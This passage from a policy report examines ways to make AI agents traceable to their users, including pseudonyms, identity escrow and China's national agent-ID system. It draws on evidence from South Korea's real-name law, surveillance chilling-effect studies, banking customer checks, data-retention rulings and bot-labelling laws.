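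Services could also slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them. Chan and colleagues argue that limiting the number of requests could reduce the damage an agent can do while leaving a service usable for people. Such limits would work best against harms that depend on volume. They could obstruct thousands of scam calls while barely affecting Ana's one question to a clinic, but they would not have stopped the single false tip in Philadelphia. Very strict limits would amount to a refusal for anyone who relies on an agent for everyday tasks.

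Finally, courts could consider whether a user adopted IDs and other safeguards when deciding how much responsibility that user bears for harm. Chan and colleagues suggest this for people who run their own agents, and compare it to US health-privacy law, under which good security practices can reduce a company's fines. This would reward identification without requiring it for access. But it would have little influence on criminals who don't expect to be found, and a victim could recover less money from a user who followed the standard.

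### Hiding a name while keeping it traceable

A pairwise pseudonym is a different identifier for the same person at each service. Ana's airline, clinic and recruiter would each receive a different code and could not match their records by comparing codes. If her deployer kept a list connecting the codes, it could still combine complaints about her agent and shut the agent down. This would prevent much of the tracking that a shared ID allows while keeping the ID's main benefit. Services might still match records through names, payment details or the timing of activity, and the deployer's list would be a target for hackers and governments.

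Under identity escrow, the name behind an agent's identifying code stays hidden unless a designated authority has it revealed. The idea has been traced to the cryptographer David Chaum, who argued in 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everyone. Later cryptographers designed systems that divide the power to reveal a name among several parties. For example, it might be mathematically impossible to reveal a name unless any three of five parties cooperate.

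Such a system needs secure ways to manage and recover the parties' keys, and a lawful investigation can fail if too few of the parties are available. A government might also appoint all five. Still, He and colleagues acknowledge that this approach resists abuse better than the one they describe in China, which relies on separate institutions.

### China's national system

The Chinese system applies identity escrow to agents. As He and colleagues describe it, a person first opens an application from the State Information Center, a government body. The application sends the person to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their identity, including with a face check. The service returns a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name. The number is a pairwise pseudonym, meaning the same person would have a different one at any other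 organisation that uses the service.

The person then installs software from the State Information Center on their own computer, phone or cloud account. Each agent keeps a private cryptographic key, and the person registers the matching public key with the center. The center issues a credential that links the agent to the person's pseudonymous account. China's internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent a readable address, similar to an email address.

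When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to prove that a verified person or organisation is responsible for it. The service checks the proof and keeps a record, but does not learn who that is. To identify the user, a legal authority must first compel the State Information Center to provide the agent's reference number, then compel the ministry to match that number to a name.

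| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and legal identity | The link to the agent |
| State Information Center | Reference number, pseudonymous account, agent's public key and address | The person's identity |
| CNNIC | Agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
| Business | Agent's identifier and proofs from its calls | The reference number and the person's identity |
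| Legal authority, after both steps | The link between the agent and the person | |

A hacker who stole either agency's database would not get the full link, and a business could not sell or disclose an identity it never received. But the separation depends on law and procedure. Both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues say that a state able to compel both can identify the user. No technical barrier blocks an improper order, nobody notifies the user, and no single body can currently check the whole process from the agencies' separate logs.

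The system also leaves much of the tracking problem unsolved. An agent uses the same identifier for every verified call to every service, so each service can link all the calls it receives from that agent. Services could also combine their records, and one that knew the user's name could pass it to the others. The pairwise number protects the user's identity within the government system but does not give the agent a different identifier at each service. The State Information Center can also link all the agents that one person registers.

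Sub-agents can share their parent's key, but a trace then identifies only the group's owner, not the agent that acted. Victims cannot identify an agent's user themselves and must persuade the authorities to begin a trace. Authorised government bodies can also ask the center to block a person's agents without learning the person's name. He and his colleagues say that the rules for appealing such a block remain unsettled.

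Registration is voluntary under current law, though it would become harder to avoid if more services required it. He and his colleagues consider escrow appropriate where businesses pose a greater threat to users than the state does and where courts effectively restrain the authorities. They advise against using it without that restraint. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions, so their paper does not settle whether the system would protect a user the state wanted to find.

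The paper's four authors are also not independent. The first author, Yifan He, runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and part-owns the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the national register of organisations. Their July 2026 paper describes a system in internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter, and contains no data on its use. They promise to report cases of misuse and the number of traces in a later version, where government secrecy rules allow. They caution that a count of zero traces could mean that the system deters abuse, has few users or is new.

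## What real-name rules, customer checks and data retention have shown

With no data yet from China's system, the closest evidence comes from older rules that identified people or recorded what they did.

### Identification and abuse in South Korea

In July 2007 South Korea began to require large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their message boards. A bipartisan push for the law followed several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments (Lee 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). Users could still post under a nickname, but the website could find out who they were, an arrangement close to identity binding for agents.

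Most websites relied on credit-rating agencies, which checked a user's name against details such as a national registration number. The website had to keep the identity record for as long as the user's post stayed online and for six months afterwards. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of its 2012 ruling, the rule covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

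In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) compared two forums subject to the real-name law. People used nicknames on a web portal's forum, while a newspaper's forum showed real names regardless of the law. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and in the matching period in 2006.

| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
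|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 (law takes effect) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no change in law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 (law takes effect) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no change in law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Over six months, the share of posts with swear words on the nickname forum fell from 5.58% to 3.26%, which suggests that the rule curbed some abuse. But the share on the real-name forum had dropped by 1.7 percentage points in 2006 without any change in the law, so a fall of this size can have other causes. The number of posts with swear words on the nickname forum rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month, even as their share fell, because total posting more than doubled.

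Cho and Kim also followed people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law. Compared with similar users a year earlier, those who had posted only once were less likely to swear again the following month, but the most frequent posters were more likely to. Part of the overall fall may therefore reflect a change in who was posting. Most large Korean sites already verified names at sign-up before 2007, so the study does not compare identified users with fully anonymous ones.

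Poynter (2012) relays a TechCrunch report that research by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. The Constitutional Court of Korea, which had the commission's research before it, saw no evidence that defamatory or insulting posts had become significantly rarer.

Hackers also targeted the identity records. In July 2011 they stole the data of about 35 million users of the websites Nate and Cyworld, including names and national ID numbers, as AP reported in *SKorea* (2011). The rule obliged websites to keep identity records that they might otherwise have deleted, though it was probably not the only reason the sites held this information, since many had checked identities before it began.

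On 23 August 2012 the court unanimously struck down the rule. It accepted the aim of reducing abuse but found that less intrusive measures could achieve it. Investigators could trace offenders through their internet addresses, and victims could have posts removed or seek compensation. Offenders could evade the rule by using someone else's name and number, and other users could move to foreign websites or to social networks, which the rule did not cover. Foreigners without a registration number could not post at all. The judges cited the risk of leaks, though not the 2011 breach.

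The court has since ruled differently for different types of site. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), it rejected identity checks for political comments on news sites. In *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022), it upheld them on public bodies' message boards. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that the vote to uphold was five to four.

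### Ways round an agent ID

Users could evade agent IDs in similar ways. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues concede that someone could lend an ID, or use an identified agent to buy something and pass it on, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager. Lenders would risk lasting damage to the ID's reputation, but Chan and colleagues see no easy way to track goods once they are passed on.

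Besides running an agent at home, a user could build one from several deployers' systems, none of which seems important enough on its own to justify an identifier, as Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents*. An agent could also operate a website as a person would, instead of using the interface provided for software. High-risk services might respond by asking for proof of human identity, but agents could forge documents or use stolen ones, which a breach like the Korean one would supply in large numbers.

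Agent IDs could be harder to avoid than South Korea's real-name rule in one respect. Korean users could avoid identifying themselves by using a foreign website, but a bank that requires agent IDs can turn away an unidentified agent wherever its deployer is based.

The Korean figures are a poor guide to how much this would achieve. They concern insults, which people may hold back if they expect to be traced. A professional scammer plans ahead, and the threat of punishment cannot stop an agent from malfunctioning. An ID might still help a deployer shut down a malfunctioning agent, a benefit the Korean figures don't measure.

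### Deterring lawful use

The Korean rule may also have driven away people who had done nothing wrong. Of those who posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31% posted again the next month, compared with 37% in the same period of 2006. On the real-name forum, 54% posted again, up from 43% in 2006. Cho and Kim found no lasting fall in participation, which seemed to depend more on political events. Their figures do not show how many of those who left had been abusive.

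Showing a person's past activity can have a similar effect without revealing a name. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, studied a website that began to display users' comment histories. Malicious comments fell, but so did the total number of comments. An agent ID that stays the same across interactions could also deter lawful use.

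There is more research on government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, about the National Security Agency's monitoring of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then became less willing to read Wikipedia articles about terrorism, even though reading such articles is legal.

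Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

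Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures, but they might have been falling anyway. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates the trend before an event and looks for a break from it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃Pₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the number of views in month t, Dₜ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and Pₜ is the number of months since they began. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the original monthly trend, β₂ is the sudden change, and β₃ is the change in trend. εₜ is the variation that the model does not explain.

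With all 48 articles included, the model shows a sudden drop of 995,085 views, over 30% of the total for May 2013, and no significant change in trend. But two conflicts in Gaza had caused enormous spikes in views of the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, or just under 25%, and monthly views went from rising by 41,421 a month to falling by 26,092 a month. The immediate drop appears with or without the Hamas article, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding it.

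Total views of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% at the time of the disclosures. If the terrorism articles shared that decline, surveillance could account for the remaining 10 or so percentage points of their drop.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises Penney's careful method but notes that the article data cover only desktop computers. Readers were gradually moving to phones, which could help explain the long decline but would less easily explain a sharp drop in a single month. Penney's comparison figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all platforms, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable.

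Other researchers found smaller or briefer effects. Penney cites Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures. Sören Preibusch examined Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor, and found that changes in behaviour soon faded.

The studies make it likely that logging would deter some use of agents, but they do not show how much. Wikipedia's readers were reacting to news of secret government surveillance, whereas an agent's user would know about the record and would have chosen the company that keeps it. The record might worry users more because it is tied to their account, or less because they already use many services that keep records. The effect would also depend on the task. Ana may not care who logs her flight search but may hesitate to have the agent contact a clinic.

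### Records used for new purposes

The records kept under South Korea's identity verification rule were meant to help victims and investigators trace abusive posters, but official access to them was routine. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) reports that the authorities obtained identity data connected with several million web pages a year, without warrants or notice to the posters. Open Net is a digital-rights group that grew out of the legal challenge to the rule, and the post's author testified against the rule in court.

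Under US know-your-customer rules, a bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. Banks also monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions to the government, and they usually aren't allowed to tell the customer about the report. The rules help investigators follow money through accounts that would otherwise be anonymous, but they also make banks a routine source of information about their customers.

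The US Supreme Court gave those customers little constitutional protection in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had obtained Mitch Miller's records from two banks with subpoenas rather than a search warrant. The court held that Miller had no legitimate expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips he had voluntarily given the banks, even though the law required the banks to keep copies. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify customers and let them object. The act applies to financial institutions, not to AI deployers in general.

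In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court limited this reasoning. The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The court held 5–4 that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. It reasoned that the records reveal a person's movements in detail and that people hardly choose freely to share them by carrying a phone. The majority called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

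A deployer's table of IDs and account names looks more like the bank records in *Miller*, while a full activity log is closer to the location records in *Carpenter* because it could reveal someone's health, work and relationships over many months. The government could reply that Ana chose to give her agent each instruction, but that argument would weaken if agents became as hard to do without as phones. Even if the government needed a warrant, private litigants could still seek the logs, as the *New York Times* did with ChatGPT conversations.

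European judges have looked more closely at the decision to keep records at all. The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telephone and internet companies to store data about everyone's communications for six months to two years so that authorities could investigate serious crime. The data showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

The Court of Justice of the EU struck down the Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* on 8 April 2014. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found the interference with privacy disproportionate because the directive's limits were inadequate. The directive covered people with no connection to any crime, did not require a court or independent body to approve access, and lacked adequate safeguards against misuse. Without relying on a documented case of misuse, the judges found that the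 data could reveal people's habits, movements and social relationships, and that storing it could make people feel constantly watched.

A law requiring full logs of every personal agent would face an objection similar to the one against the EU's Data Retention Directive, and those logs would also contain what people had asked for. The AI Act's logging duties are easier to defend because they concern high-risk systems, although their minimum retention period of six months matches the directive's. The EU's Court of Justice has also become more willing to accept limited identification. In a 2024 case about online copyright infringement, it allowed authorities to link internet addresses to names if strict technical separation of the stored data prevented them from drawing detailed conclusions about people's lives.

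In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending customer checks from banking to cloud computing. Cloud companies would verify customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the US government. They wanted a threshold that would spare most other customers these checks.

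In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader identity check. US cloud companies would have to ask every customer whether they were foreign, verify the identity of those who were, however little computing power they used, and report any who were training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

Such checks could reach some people who rent computers to run their own agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also ask customers with large deployments for proof of identifiers or logs. But running one agent takes far less computing power than training an advanced model, so a threshold like Egan and Heim's would miss most small-scale scammers. Removing the threshold would mean collecting the identities of many ordinary customers.

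### Labelling a machine without naming its user

Chan and colleagues note that a flag showing only that an AI agent is involved would resemble the disclosure that existing bot laws require. California's law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot, without giving a name.

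Early drafts of the bill went further, requiring bots to identify themselves whatever their purpose and platforms to investigate users' reports of unlabelled bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, objected that people could use false reports to silence opponents, and that a human accused of being a bot might have to give up anonymity to prove otherwise. It also warned that the drafts would burden harmless bots used for art or satire. Legislators narrowed the bill and removed the reporting system.

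Facebook's real-name policy shows how reports of fake names can harm lawful users. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* quotes Richard Allan, then the company's policy director for Europe, who argued that fake accounts threatened "the integrity of our whole system". In 2014 one user reported several hundred accounts belonging to drag performers and others as fake, and Facebook demanded identification from their owners. The policy also locked out Native Americans whose real names reviewers thought were invented, and endangered transgender people and stalking victims who had reasons to use another name. Facebook apologised that October. In late 2015 it began requiring more information from people who reported a name and letting users explain their circumstances.

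A label for agents would not expose anyone's name in this way, but services that had to find unlabelled agents could still demand that people identify themselves. As agents get better at imitating people, a service may be unable to tell an unlabelled agent from a person without asking for proof. Chan and colleagues mention proof of personhood, which lets someone show that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. That could spare people from identifying themselves, but a person could still pass the check and then hand the session to an agent.
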